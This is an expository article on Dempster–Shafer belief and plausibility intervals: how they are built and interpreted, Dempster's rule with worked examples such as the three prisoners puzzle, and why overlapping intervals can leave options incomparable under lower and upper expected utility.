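# Choosing between options when Shafer's belief and plausibility intervals overlap

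## What belief and plausibility intervals are and how to build them

Dempster–Shafer theory, also called "evidence theory" or the "theory of belief functions", is a mathematical framework for reasoning from incomplete evidence. Ordinary probability theory gives a proposition one number, but this theory gives it two: *belief*, which measures how far the evidence supports the proposition, and *plausibility*, which measures how far the evidence leaves it open. The two numbers form an interval between 0 and 1. A claim supported by a good witness, with no evidence against it, might get [0.9, 1], and a claim on which nobody has any evidence gets [0, 1]. Auditors, engineers and physicians have worked with such intervals, but choosing between options can be hard when their intervals overlap. If one investment is worth between 3 and 8 and another between 5 and 6, the theory alone may not determine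 which is better.

Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, finds the reasoning behind Dempster-Shafer theory in Bishop George Hooper's rules for weighing testimony (1699) and in later work by Jakob Bernoulli and Johann Heinrich Lambert. The modern version began in the 1960s, when the Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster published a series of articles on "upper and lower probabilities", pairs of bounds that he drew from data without first assuming a probability for each hypothesis. Glenn Shafer took Dempster's course in 1971 as a doctoral student. He soon asked why the same calculus should not apply to everyday evidence that has nothing to do with statistics, as Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*. He renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and published the result in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Jeff Barnett introduced the name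 "Dempster-Shafer" in 1981, according to *Foreword*, Dempster and Shafer's preface to a collection of classic papers.

In his 1976 book, Shafer explained how to judge evidence but not how to act on that judgement. According to Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, other researchers had been trying to fill this gap for some forty years. Shafer drafted his own answer in 1982 but didn't publish it until 2016.

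### The Bayesian starting point

Bayesian practice, the standard approach to decisions under uncertainty, begins with a list of possible states of the world. The decision-maker gives each state a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is true. This makes probabilities additive, so the probabilities of a proposition and its negation always sum to 1.

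To choose, the decision-maker also scores what each option would bring in each state. The score is a *utility*, a number for how much she wants that outcome. The *expected utility* of an option f is its average utility, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(f) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here pⱼ is the probability of state j and uⱼ is the utility of f in that state. She picks the option with the highest total. Since every option has a single number, either one of any two options ranks higher or they tie, and overlap cannot occur.

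In an investment example from Denœux, stock X pays 49, 70 or 2 depending on which of three economic scenarios occurs, and stock Y pays 22, 76 or 25. An investor who gives each scenario a probability of 1/3 gets an expected utility of about 40.3 for X and 41 for Y, so she buys Y.

Shafer objected to the probabilities that go into the formula. If someone gives a proposition a probability of 0.05, additivity requires a probability of 0.95 for its negation, whether or not there is any evidence for the negation. The low probability could reflect strong evidence against the proposition or merely a lack of evidence for it, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

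Seidenfeld (1981) rejects other parts of Shafer's theory but accepts this complaint, and illustrates it in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* with a strangely bent coin. Someone who knows nothing about the coin cannot express that ignorance by giving heads a probability of 0, because that would mean being certain that heads will not come up. The traditional solution, which Laplace made famous, is the *principle of indifference*, which gives all possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Heads then gets 1/2. But 1/2 is also the right probability for a coin that someone knows to be fair, so the principle makes ignorance look like knowledge. And if the coin might also land on its edge, there are three possibilities and the probability of heads drops to 1/3.

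The best-known example in the 1976 book shows this dependence on the list of possibilities. Someone with no evidence about whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius, following the principle of indifference, gives 1/2 to life and 1/2 to no life. If the possibilities are instead life, planets without life, and no planets, equal shares give life 1/3, even though nobody has learned anything new about Sirius. A different list can also raise the probability. In *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, Dubois splits life beyond Earth into "animal life" and "vegetation only", which raises the probability of life from 1/2 to 2/3.

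An investor can lose money over this. In the example of the two stocks, she could split the first economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars. The payoffs do not change, since neither stock depends on Mars. But there are now four states with a probability of 1/4 each, so the first scenario counts double, and the expected utilities become 42.5 for X and 36.25 for Y. The investor buys X. If she then learns that Mars is lifeless, she deletes the extra state and goes back to Y.

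This shows that the principle of indifference fails as a general recipe for representing ignorance. It is not an objection to a Bayesian who sets probabilities by judgement, since she can fix the probability of life near Sirius first and divide the remainder however she likes. But she must still name a number, and that number enters the expected-utility formula exactly as one based on a thousand observations would.

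### Frame, mass, belief and plausibility

Shafer's remedy was to let evidence support a set of possibilities without dividing that support among its members. The construction starts with a *frame of discernment*, written Θ, which is a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A proposition is a subset of the frame. In an example from *Respecting evidence* (Smith, 2022), the frame is six suspects (Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave, Edwina and Frank), and the proposition "a woman did it" is the set {Alice, Carol, Edwina}.

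A *mass function* m then spreads a total weight of 1 over the subsets of the frame. It has to meet two conditions:

m(∅) = 0, and the sum of m(A) over all subsets A of Θ is 1.

The empty set ∅ gets no mass because one of the possibilities must be true. m(A) is the weight of the evidence that supports A but no smaller subset of A. Sets with positive mass are called *focal sets*. Smith compares assigning mass to sawing a metal rod of unit mass into slices and laying them on scales that have one pan for every non-empty subset. Six suspects require 63 pans, but a typical piece of evidence puts mass on only one or two.

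Suppose a witness reports that a woman left the building, and the detective trusts this to degree 0.6. The mass function is m({Alice, Carol, Edwina}) = 0.6 and m(Θ) = 0.4. The 0.4 goes to the whole frame Θ rather than to the men, because a mistaken witness is no evidence that a man did it. The 0.6 belongs to the set of three women and is not divided into 0.2 for each. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, makes the same point about a car whose sensor reports "pedestrian or vehicle" and has a 10% chance of malfunction. Assigning a mass of 0.9 to the pair is different from assigning 0.45 to each.

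Belief and plausibility both come from adding up masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that share a member with A = 1 − Bel(not-A)

The belief in A is the total mass of the evidence that implies A. If Alice did it then a woman did it, so any mass on {Alice} counts towards the belief in "a woman did it". The plausibility of A is the total mass of the evidence that does not rule A out. With the single witness above, "a woman did it" has the *belief interval* [0.6, 1]. The interval for Alice alone is [0, 1], since no evidence singles her out or excludes her, and the interval for Bob is [0, 0.4]. Belief is not additive here, because each of the three women has a belief of 0 but the three together have 0.6.

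The width of the interval is the total mass of the focal sets that share members with both A and not-A, as Gordon and Shortliffe explain in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. This mass might later become support for A, or it might not.

Dividing each mass among the members of its set, in any proportions, gives an ordinary probability distribution. The distributions made this way are called the *compatible probabilities*. Each assigns A a probability between Bel(A) and Pl(A), and both bounds can be reached. Whether the interval describes an unknown probability inside it is disputed.

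### One witness

A single witness is the simplest source of an interval, and Shafer uses witnesses as his yardstick for evidence of every kind. In his example a friend, Betty, says that a limb has fallen on his car. His probability that Betty is reliable is 0.9. If she is reliable, what she says is true. If she is unreliable, it may be true or false; she might be right by luck. So the frame is {fell, did not fall}, a mass of 0.9 goes to {fell}, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the whole frame. Adding up gives

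Bel(fell) = 0.9 and Pl(fell) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

The belief interval for "a limb fell" is [0.9, 1], and for "no limb fell" it is [0, 0.1]. The lower bound of 0 in the second interval means only that Betty's report gives no reason to think the car escaped, whereas a probability of 0 would mean certainty that it was hit.

A Bayesian who accepted the 0.9 would also need the probability q that a limb fell if Betty is unreliable. The probability that a limb fell would then be 0.9 + 0.1q. This runs from 0.9 to 1 as q runs from 0 to 1, so the belief interval contains exactly the answers that different choices of q would produce. A Bayesian might also worry that an unlikely story is some reason to doubt the teller, so perhaps the 0.9 should fall once Betty has spoken. Shafer leaves it unchanged because he judges that nothing else he knows about limbs and cars bears on whether Betty is reliable.

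### Two witnesses and Dempster's rule

A second witness, Sally, is also reliable with probability 0.9, independently of Betty. If Sally confirms the story, a limb fell unless both women are unreliable. The probability that both are unreliable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so belief rises to 0.99 and the interval narrows to [0.99, 1].

If Sally instead says that no limb fell, there are four cases to consider:

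| | Sally reliable (0.9) | Sally unreliable (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Betty reliable (0.9) | contradiction: 0.81 | limb fell: 0.09 |
| Betty unreliable (0.1) | no limb fell: 0.09 | could be either: 0.01 |

The women cannot both be reliable, so we discard the case with weight 0.81. The weights of the other three cases total 0.19, so we divide each by 0.19 to make them sum to 1. This leaves a mass of 9/19 on "fell", 9/19 on "did not fall" and 1/19 on the whole frame. Belief that a limb fell is 9/19 and plausibility is 10/19, which gives an interval of about [0.47, 0.53].

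*Dempster's rule* is the same procedure for any two mass functions m₁ and m₂ on one frame. Multiply the masses of every pair of focal sets, give the product to the intersection of the pair, throw away the products whose sets have no member in common, and rescale. For every non-empty set A,

m(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] ÷ (1 − K)

where K, the amount of conflict, is the sum of the products over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅. In the dispute between Betty and Sally K is 0.81. If K equals 1 the two bodies of evidence flatly contradict each other and the rule gives no answer. The order in which the evidence comes in makes no difference.

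With more than two possibilities the rule can narrow the field step by step. Gordon and Shortliffe take a patient with jaundice and a frame of four causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. One observation supports {hepatitis, cirrhosis} to degree 0.6. Another speaks against hepatitis to degree 0.7, and so puts 0.7 on the set of the other three causes. The sets overlap in cirrhosis, which receives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 even though neither observation pointed to cirrhosis in particular. A third observation then supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. It clashes with much of what came before (K is 0.56), and after rescaling the picture has turned round:

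| Cause | Interval after two observations | Interval after three |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | [0, 0.30] | [0.55, 0.68] |
| Cirrhosis | [0.42, 1] | [0.19, 0.45] |
| Gallstones | [0, 0.40] | [0, 0.18] |
| Pancreatic cancer | [0, 0.40] | [0, 0.18] |

### What the rule requires

Multiplying the masses makes sense only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that whatever might make one of them misleading has no bearing on the others. Shafer gives an example in which Betty and Sally both say they heard a burglar in the house. A dog could have fooled them both, so he cannot simply combine their reports. Instead, he adds the possibility of a dog to the frame, treats the evidence about its presence as a third item alongside the evidence about each woman's reliability, and combines all three.

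Seidenfeld doubts that one can always tell when this kind of fix is necessary. For example, the errors of two measuring instruments may or may not be correlated. Neither instrument's errors, taken alone, reveal anything about the correlation, so each half of the data yields a mass function that puts everything on the whole frame, and Dempster's rule combines the two into another that is equally uninformative. Yet the paired errors are highly informative. Seidenfeld argues that a probability model can at least express how one reading depends on the other, whereas the theory of belief functions has no internal test of whether two items of evidence are distinct. Shafer does not claim that it has one. He treats independence as the same kind of judgement as the numbers themselves, and the objection is best taken as putting the burden of that judgement on whoever divided up the evidence.

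A more notorious objection concerns the rescaling. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, imagined two doctors. One puts 0.99 on a brain tumour and 0.01 on meningitis; the other puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on meningitis. Meningitis is the only diagnosis they share, so after rescaling it gets a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The arithmetic is correct, but neither doctor has left any mass on the whole frame, so each completely rules out the other's favourite diagnosis. Shafer's theory allows for *discounting*, which shrinks a source's masses and moves the difference to the whole frame. If each doctor is only 90% trustworthy, the rule gives tumour and concussion about 0.47 each, gives meningitis about 0.01, and leaves 0.05 uncommitted. This result is sensible and close to the one for Betty and Sally. Zadeh's case is a good reason to distrust any combination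 in which K is close to 1, and to ask whether the sources deserved full trust.

### Building an interval from everyday evidence

Few real problems come with witnesses of known reliability. *Two Theories of Probability* (Shafer, 1981) gives the fullest worked example of such a problem. Shafer asks which part of his Kansas house came first, the section with a concrete floor or the section with an oak floor. He builds the frame from three yes-or-no questions about the house, which allow eight combinations, and removes one as too fantastic. He then divides what he knows into five items, decides which set of possibilities each item supports, and scores the strength of that support as if it were the reliability of a witness. The partition between the sections clearly looked as if it rested on the concrete floor, so he scores that item 0.98. Stubs of old rafters in the attic get 0.8. A neighbour's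 hesitant memory that the house had been a quarry office gets 0.2, but the inference from a quarry office to a concrete floor is shaky (0.4), so the item contributes only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Combining the five items with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.98 that the concrete section came first. No item supports the opposite, so the plausibility is 1.

In his later talk, Shafer compared this analysis with a Bayesian analysis of the same house. The Bayesian analysis needed a prior probability for each of the seven possibilities and, for each new item of evidence, an estimate of how much likelier that item would be under one possibility than under another. The resulting probabilities for the concrete section add up to more than 0.99, and the two methods agree on the question that mattered. But a Bayesian must judge how likely the rafter stubs would have been if the oak section had come first,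 whereas someone using Shafer's method judges only how strongly the stubs support the possibilities they favour. Both sets of numbers rest on judgement rather than measurement, and Shafer calls his own 0.98 for the partition "ultimately simply a probability judgment".

### Ordinary probability and complete ignorance

Ordinary probability is the special case in which every focal set contains just one possibility. No focal set then overlaps both a proposition and its negation, so belief equals plausibility for every proposition and each interval is a single point. A decision-maker with such evidence can compute expected utilities exactly as a Bayesian does.

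At the other extreme is the *vacuous* mass function, which puts all its mass on the whole frame. It represents complete ignorance, so every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible gets the interval [0, 1]. Splitting the possibilities more finely doesn't change this. Life near Sirius gets [0, 1] whether the alternative is "no life" or the longer list of "planets without life" and "no planets". Dubois points out that no single probability distribution can represent complete ignorance in this way. A frame of three possibilities has six propositions that are neither certain nor impossible. Someone completely ignorant should treat all six alike, but no probability distribution gives them all the same value.

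Shafer wanted to distinguish evidence of even odds from a lack of evidence, and the intervals do this. The interval for heads is [0.5, 0.5] for a coin that has come up heads in half of many thousands of tosses, but [0, 1] for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. A Bayesian who follows the principle of indifference assigns 0.5 to heads for both coins.

However, the width of an interval does not fully describe the state of the evidence. Combining Betty's and Sally's reports gave [0.47, 0.53], which is almost the same as the interval for the well-tested coin, even though both reports were strong and at least one must be unreliable. The rescaling removed a conflict of 0.81 that the interval does not show. A decision-maker who wants to know whether an interval near one half reflects settled odds or conflicting sources has to record K as well.

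## Settling what the interval means before using it

The rules for masses produce the same interval however one interprets its two numbers. Some researchers interpret them as bounds on an unknown probability, Shafer interprets them as the strength of the evidence, and others interpret them as prices for bets. The interpretation often makes no difference to a single choice on fixed evidence, but it can determine which option looks better once new evidence comes in.

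### Bounds on an unknown probability

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Smith gives a mass of 1/3 to {red} and 2/3 to {black, yellow}, so the belief interval for drawing a black ball is [0, 2/3]. The urn contains a definite number of black balls, so drawing black has a true probability, which lies in the interval.

People who read every belief interval this way rely on a theorem that Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, trace back to Dempster. For every proposition A,

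Bel(A) = the minimum of P(A), and Pl(A) = the maximum of P(A),

where P ranges over all the compatible probabilities. To see why, imagine sharing out the masses. A focal set inside A has to leave its mass in A. A focal set with members both inside and outside A can send all its mass to the outside members, and when every such set does so, P(A) falls to Bel(A). When they all send it inside, P(A) rises to Pl(A). For the urn, the two extremes are no black balls and sixty.

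On this reading, if one option has a higher expected utility than another under every compatible probability, the decision-maker can choose it without knowing which probability is correct. When she learns B, she can update each compatible probability of A in the ordinary way, dividing P(A and B) by P(B), and then take the minimum and maximum of the results.

But the compatible probabilities may include some that she had reason to exclude. Fagin and Halpern give an example with three possibilities, a, b and c, where a and b are equally likely and each has a probability from 1/4 to 1/2. The belief function gives the interval [1/4, 1/2] for both a and b but doesn't record that their probabilities are equal. As a result, the conversion preserves only an overlap between the values of a bet on a and a bet on b, which were equal before.

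A belief function cannot represent every state of knowledge. Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) gives an example in which all we know about three exclusive possibilities is that each has a probability of at most 1/2. Each pair would then need a belief of 1/2 and each single possibility a belief of 0. That requires a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1. Someone with this kind of knowledge should keep the set of probabilities itself.

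In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer doubts that people often know such bounds. Sampling yields estimates and confidence intervals, not certainty that the true distribution belongs to a particular set. A known frequency may also be the wrong one for the case. For example, a homeowner can learn little from the Los Angeles burglary rate about whether someone is burgling this house on this sunny afternoon.

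### Strength of support

Shafer chose the name "belief function" to stop readers from taking Dempster's lower probabilities as bounds. For him, Bel(A) measures how strongly the evidence supports A. *Constructive Probability* (Shafer, 1981) explains this number by comparing evidence to a message in a random code. A sender picks a code from a known list, with known chances, and uses it to encode a true message. The receiver does not know which code was picked, so she decodes the message with each one. Each decoding gives a statement of the form "the truth is in A". The mass m(A) is the total chance of the codes that give exactly A, and Bel(A) is the total chance of the codes whose decoded message implies A.

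Laskey (2013) illustrates the comparison with a spy's coded message in *Belief in Belief Functions*, and Pichon (2025) still teaches it with the same example in *Introduction to belief functions*. A spy sent to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn sends back the word BANANA. There is a 2/3 chance that she used a code in which this means the enemy will not attack, and a 1/3 chance that she used one in which it means she could not tell. So {no attack} gets a mass of 2/3, the whole frame gets 1/3, and the interval for "no attack" is [2/3, 1]. The 2/3 and 1/3 are probabilities of the codes, and nobody has assigned a probability to the attack itself.

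Real evidence rarely arrives in a random code, and Shafer offers the story only as a standard of comparison. Giving Betty's report 0.9 means judging it as strong as a message with a 0.9 chance of meaning what she said and a 0.1 chance of meaning nothing. The comparison also justifies the steps of Dempster's rule. The receiver of two messages multiplies the chances because the senders picked their codes independently, and she discards contradictory pairs because both messages are true.

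Shafer argues that someone who bet on A at the rate Bel(A) would at least break even over a long series of such messages. For a gamble with several payoffs, he takes the worst payoff that each message leaves possible and averages those payoffs over the messages. This average equals the lowest expected payoff under any compatible probability. So when the evidence is fixed, the support and bounds readings give the same price for a gamble.

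### Prices for bets

Peter Williams, reviewing Shafer's 1976 book, asked what a "degree of belief" means and why it should obey Shafer's rules. Bayesians can answer both questions by pointing to bets, and Williams wanted a similar answer here. A natural answer is to interpret Bel and Pl as buying and selling prices. Bel(A) is the most a person will pay for a ticket worth 1 if A is true, and Pl(A) is the least she will accept to sell one. The selling price follows from the buying price, since selling a ticket on A amounts to buying one on not-A.

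Someone with the interval [2/3, 1] for "no attack" will pay up to 2/3 for the ticket and will not sell one for less than 1. She does not trade at prices in between. This reading, which Peter Walley has studied thoroughly, therefore supports decisions about whether to trade without assuming a hidden probability. Shafer sees nothing irrational in a gap between the prices, but he finds the reading incomplete as a theory of evidence because it does not explain why a person has these prices. Avoiding a sure loss requires the buying prices to be the minimum of some set of probabilities, but they need not form a belief function. Pearl's example of three possibilities with at most 1/2 each meets the requirement without giving one.

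### The three prisoners

An old puzzle shows how the readings differ. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, was chosen at random to be pardoned, and the other two will die. Art asks the jailer to name one man, Bob or Carl, who will die. The jailer knows the result, does not lie, and will not tell Art his own fate. The jailer names Bob. How likely is it now that Art has the pardon?

Fagin and Halpern use a frame of four possibilities, each pairing the prisoner who has the pardon with the one the jailer names: (Art, Bob), (Art, Carl), (Bob, Carl) and (Carl, Bob). The draw gives each prisoner a 1/3 chance of the pardon. Art's 1/3 goes to the set {(Art, Bob), (Art, Carl)} as a whole, because nobody knows which of Bob and Carl the jailer would name if Art had the pardon. The interval is [1/3, 1/3] for Art's pardon and [1/3, 2/3] for "the jailer names Bob".

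To apply Dempster's rule, we represent the answer as a mass of 1 on the set of two possibilities in which the jailer names Bob. Bob's third contradicts the answer, so it drops out. All of Art's third moves to (Art, Bob), and Carl's third stays where it was. After rescaling, Art and Carl have 1/2 each, so the interval for Art's pardon is [1/2, 1/2].

Updating every compatible probability gives a different result. Let x be the chance that the jailer names Bob if Art has the pardon. The probability that Art has the pardon and the jailer names Bob is x/3, and the total probability that he names Bob is (1 + x)/3. Dividing gives

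P(Art has the pardon, given that the jailer names Bob) = x/(1 + x).

This runs from 0 to 1/2 as x runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1/3 if the jailer chooses at random. Fagin and Halpern derive general formulas for these bounds, which hold whenever Bel(B) is above 0:

Bel(A given B) = Bel(A∩B) ÷ [Bel(A∩B) + Pl(not-A∩B)]

Pl(A given B) = Pl(A∩B) ÷ [Pl(A∩B) + Bel(not-A∩B)]

With Dempster's rule, the plausibility of A after learning B is instead Pl(A∩B) ÷ Pl(B). The resulting interval never extends beyond the other one, and Kyburg proved in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* that the same holds when the new evidence is uncertain.

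Suppose an onlooker who knows only what Art knows can choose between a sure 40 and a ticket that pays 100 if Art has the pardon.

| | Interval for Art's pardon | Value of the ticket | Compared with a sure 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jailer answers | [1/3, 1/3] | 33.3 | worse |
| After, by Dempster's rule | [1/2, 1/2] | 50 | better |
| After, updating every compatible probability | [0, 1/2] | 0 to 50 | incomparable |

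*Incomparable* means that neither option ranks at least as high as the other, which is different from a tie. To prefer the ticket, the onlooker would need a reason to think x is above 2/3.

Fagin and Halpern explain where the 1/2 comes from. It is the right answer for a jailer who names Bob whenever he can, so that x is 1. But Dempster's rule would also have given Art 1/2 if the jailer had named Carl. That answer is right only for a jailer who names Carl whenever he can, so the rule cannot be right in both cases for the same jailer.

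Williams objected to the same feature of the rule in terms of bets. Suppose someone will pay up to p for a ticket on B, and up to q for a ticket on A that is refunded if B is false. She is then in effect willing to pay p × q for a ticket on "A and B". The belief that the jailer names Bob is 1/3, and once he does, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1/2 in Art's pardon. The product is 1/6, but the belief both that Art has the pardon and that the jailer names Bob is 0.

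Shafer replies that the prices clash only if the price of a refundable bet must stay the same after its condition comes true. On his theory, the onlooker would pay nothing for the refundable ticket before the jailer answers and up to 1/2 afterwards. He sees no reason why betting as such should forbid this change. He does accept the requirement of a fixed price when the evidence is partial knowledge of the chances that produced the truth. The prisoners seem to be such a case, since a random draw picked the man, so Shafer's own reply supports [0, 1/2] here.

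### Where updating the bounds does worse

An example in the same article points the other way. A detective traces a burglar to a rooming house with five lodgers and assigns 0.95 to the set of five and 0.05 to the whole frame. Two lodgers then produce airtight alibis. Dempster's rule transfers the full 0.95 to the remaining three. But some of the compatible probabilities put 0.95 on the two men with alibis and nothing on the other three, who therefore still have probability 0 after conditioning on the alibis. The new interval for "one of the other three did it" is [0, 1], the same as with no evidence.

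He can avoid this by adding a judgement, such as that the five lodgers were equally likely to be the burglar. The lower bound is then 0.57 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.92. This bound now depends on the number of lodgers. With twenty lodgers and nineteen alibis it would be about 0.49, whereas Dempster's rule would still give the remaining lodger a belief of 0.95. Shafer considers this dependence on prior probabilities a weakness of the bounds. But the detective might reasonably think that nineteen alibis are some reason to doubt the lead.

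### Is belief a guide to action?

Pearl describes Bel(A) as a "probability of provability", the chance that the evidence is enough to prove A. He thinks this is usually the wrong quantity for a decision. A technician deciding which part of a circuit to replace wants the probability that the part is faulty, and a part can be very likely to be faulty even if no one can prove it. Pearl allows exceptions, such as a construction planner, who may well want to know the chance that shortages will *force* a change of design.

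His main objection concerns what he calls the "spoiled sandwich". If a person would have one degree of belief in A on learning B and another on learning not-B, her present belief should lie between them. The onlooker who uses Dempster's rule breaks this principle, because her belief in Art's pardon is 1/3 now and will be 1/2 whichever name she hears. She prefers the sure 40 today but knows she will prefer the ticket after either answer, so she would pay, say, 5 to hear the answer and then take the ticket. Since she takes it whatever the jailer says, she wins a third of the time and averages 28.3 after the fee, instead of the sure 40.

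Another of Pearl's examples involves no rescaling. Mary has made a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin, and Paul will get $1000 if Peter is right. Neither side of the coin guarantees a win, so Paul's belief that he will win is 0. Learning which sandwich Mary made would raise it to 1/2, whether it was ham or turkey. But Paul's chance of winning was 1/2 all along, because the coin is independent of the sandwich, a fact the mass function left out. When a decision-maker knows such a chance, she should use it directly to calculate the option's value.

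Pearl also warns against encoding rules as masses. For example, given the rules "if A then B" with strength 0.9 and "if not-A then B" with strength 0.7, belief in B should intuitively be at least 0.7, but Dempster's rule gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Shafer responds that the probability of A given the evidence, which Pearl prefers, sometimes does not exist because nobody has the means to construct it. He also points out that the prisoners problem first troubled Bayesians. A Bayesian who updates only on the fact that Bob will die also gets 1/2 for Art. To do better, she must update on the jailer's *saying* so, which requires a value for x, about which she may have no evidence. Shafer concludes that updating is strictly legitimate only with a *protocol*, a set of rules for what one might learn and when. Without one, he gives little weight to what a person would believe after learning B and after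 learning not-B.

This is a good answer for evidence that turns up unexpectedly. It does not help with the prisoners, where everyone knows that the jailer will name either Bob or Carl. Shafer's 1981 article contains a more useful test, which requires that how the news reached us not depend on how the random coding turned out. The jailer's answer depends on who has the pardon, so it seems to fail the test. A decision-maker should ask how news reached her before she applies Dempster's rule to it.

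Fagin and Halpern's formulas solve half of the problem. If a person's belief in A would be at least some value whether she learned B or not-B, it is already at least that value, so nobody can raise it with useless answers. But her belief can still fall on either answer, as Art's does from 1/3 to 0, and this widening of the interval matters when she makes choices in sequence. Also, if she keeps only the intervals, learning B and then C can give her different numbers from learning C and then B, whereas the order makes no difference with Dempster's rule.

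Laskey objects that the theory discards information. She changes the spy's code that has a chance of 1/3, so that BANANA now stands for both "no attack" and "could not tell". The mass function does not change, because this code still leaves both possibilities open, so the belief in "no attack" remains 2/3. Yet BANANA now fits an observation of "no attack" under either code. If the spy was as likely beforehand to observe "no attack" as to learn nothing, the probability that she observed "no attack" is 2/3 with the original codes and 3/4 with the new ones. A commander who will stand down only above 0.7 should then act differently in the two cases, although the belief function is the same in both. The new codes raise the probability whatever the starting odds, as long as neither observation was impossible.

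Laskey says a follower of Shafer would answer that if giving probabilities to the spy's observations makes no sense, there is no reason to respect what those probabilities would have implied. Laskey leaves the choice to the reader, but the objection is strong because comparing the two cases does not require knowing the starting odds.

### Two views of belief

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, argue that many of these puzzles come from mixing two uses of the same mathematics. A belief function can be a generalised probability, that is, a set of bounds, and it then makes sense to update it by updating every compatible probability. It can also represent a piece of evidence, which turns one state of opinion into another. In that case, it makes sense to combine it with other evidence using Dempster's rule.

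To add such evidence to an ordinary probability distribution, Pearl multiplies the probability of each possibility by its plausibility, then rescales the products so they sum to 1. Suppose that before Betty's report, someone thought there was a 5% chance that a limb had fallen on the car. Her report gives "fell" a plausibility of 1 and "did not fall" a plausibility of 0.1. The products are 0.05 and 0.095, so the new probability that a limb fell is 0.05 ÷ 0.145, or about 0.34.

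Halpern and Fagin's division suits most of the examples. The urn and the prisoners involve partly known chances, so the onlooker should use [0, 1/2] and treat the ticket and the sure 40 as incomparable. Betty's report and the detective's lead are evidence, and Dempster's rule fits them if the items are independent. A decision-maker should note whether each interval represents partly known chances or evidence when she builds it, because she cannot tell later from the two numbers alone.

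### Common misreadings

A belief interval is not a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of samples, and the [0.9, 1] from Betty's report does not come from such a procedure. The width of a belief interval is not a margin of error either. Pearl points out that Dempster's rule shrinks the interval for Art's pardon to a single point, although nobody has learned anything about how the jailer chooses.

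The interval also does not represent a uniform distribution between its ends. If it did, complete ignorance would give each of three exclusive possibilities an average probability of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Art's probability would average 1/4 if it were spread uniformly over [0, 1/2], but a Bayesian who treats every value of x as equally likely gets 1/3.

Finally, the true probability need not lie inside the interval unless we assume that it exists and that the endpoints bound it. Smith quotes Walley, who calls it "misleading and unnecessary" to regard a belief function as a lower bound on an unknown probability. Betty's report gives "a limb fell" the interval [0.9, 1], yet the person who began with a probability of 0.05 ended at 0.34, outside the interval.

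## Valuing each option and seeing why overlap can block a ranking

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if A is true and nothing if A is false, and the evidence gives A the belief interval [0.4, 0.7]. For simplicity, let utility equal money. The ticket's expected value is 40 if the probability of A is 0.4 and 70 if it is 0.7, so the ticket's value is the interval [40, 70].

The ticket is better than a sure 30 and worse than a sure 75 under every compatible probability. It is better than a sure 55 if A's probability is above 0.55 and worse if it is below. The interval contains probabilities both above and below 0.55, so the ticket and the sure 55 are incomparable.

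### Incomparable options are not equally good

The ticket and the 55 are incomparable, which is different from being tied. If the ticket were exactly as good as 55, then 56 would beat it, because 56 beats 55. But 56 also lies between 40 and 70, so it is incomparable with the ticket too, as are 41 and 69.

Adding a small bonus to one option can help show whether someone is indifferent between two options or finds them incomparable. Someone who is *indifferent* ranks each option at least as high as the other, so any small bonus will make them prefer the option that has it. If the options are incomparable, the person may still be unable to rank them after a small bonus is added.

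Someone who is indifferent between two options loses nothing by tossing a coin, but someone who tosses a coin between the ticket and the 55 may be giving up as much as 15 on average, and she doesn't know which choice would cost her that. She also can't sort incomparable options into groups of equals, because the ticket is incomparable with both the 55 and the 56, yet 56 is plainly better than 55.

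### Lower and upper expected utility

The ticket has only two possible payoffs. For an option f with any number of payoffs, the decision-maker goes through the focal sets and counts each one as its worst payoff, then as its best:

Lower EU(f) = the sum of m(A) × (the worst payoff of f in A) over all focal sets A

Upper EU(f) = the sum of m(A) × (the best payoff of f in A) over all focal sets A

With an ordinary probability distribution, both formulas reduce to expected utility. If all the mass is on the whole frame, the person is completely ignorant about which state is true, so the formulas give only the option's worst and best payoffs.

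A theorem connects the formulas to the compatible probabilities:

Lower EU(f) = the minimum of EU(f), and Upper EU(f) = the maximum of EU(f),

where EU(f) is the expected utility under a compatible probability, and the minimum and maximum range over all of them. The proof works as it did for belief and plausibility. However we share out m(A), it contributes at least m(A) times the worst payoff in A, and exactly that much if all of it goes to a possibility with the worst payoff. We can share out each mass without regard to the others, so a single distribution reaches all these minima at once. The same argument with best payoffs gives the maximum.

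Subtracting one formula from the other gives the interval's width, the sum of m(A) × (best payoff in A − worst payoff in A). The width therefore depends on both the option and the evidence. Giang and Shenoy (2010), in *A Decision Theory for Partially Consonant Belief Functions*, call a proposition *ambiguous* if some focal set shares members with both the proposition and its negation. A bet on an unambiguous proposition has a single value, no matter how vague the rest of the evidence is.

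The interval value of a package of options is not simply the sum of their separate intervals. A second ticket that pays 100 if A is false is worth [30, 60]. Adding the two intervals gives [70, 130], but anyone who holds both tickets receives exactly 100. The lower value of one ticket is based on A being improbable and the lower value of the other on A being probable, and these assumptions cannot both hold. Someone valuing a package should therefore add its payoffs in each possibility before applying the formulas.

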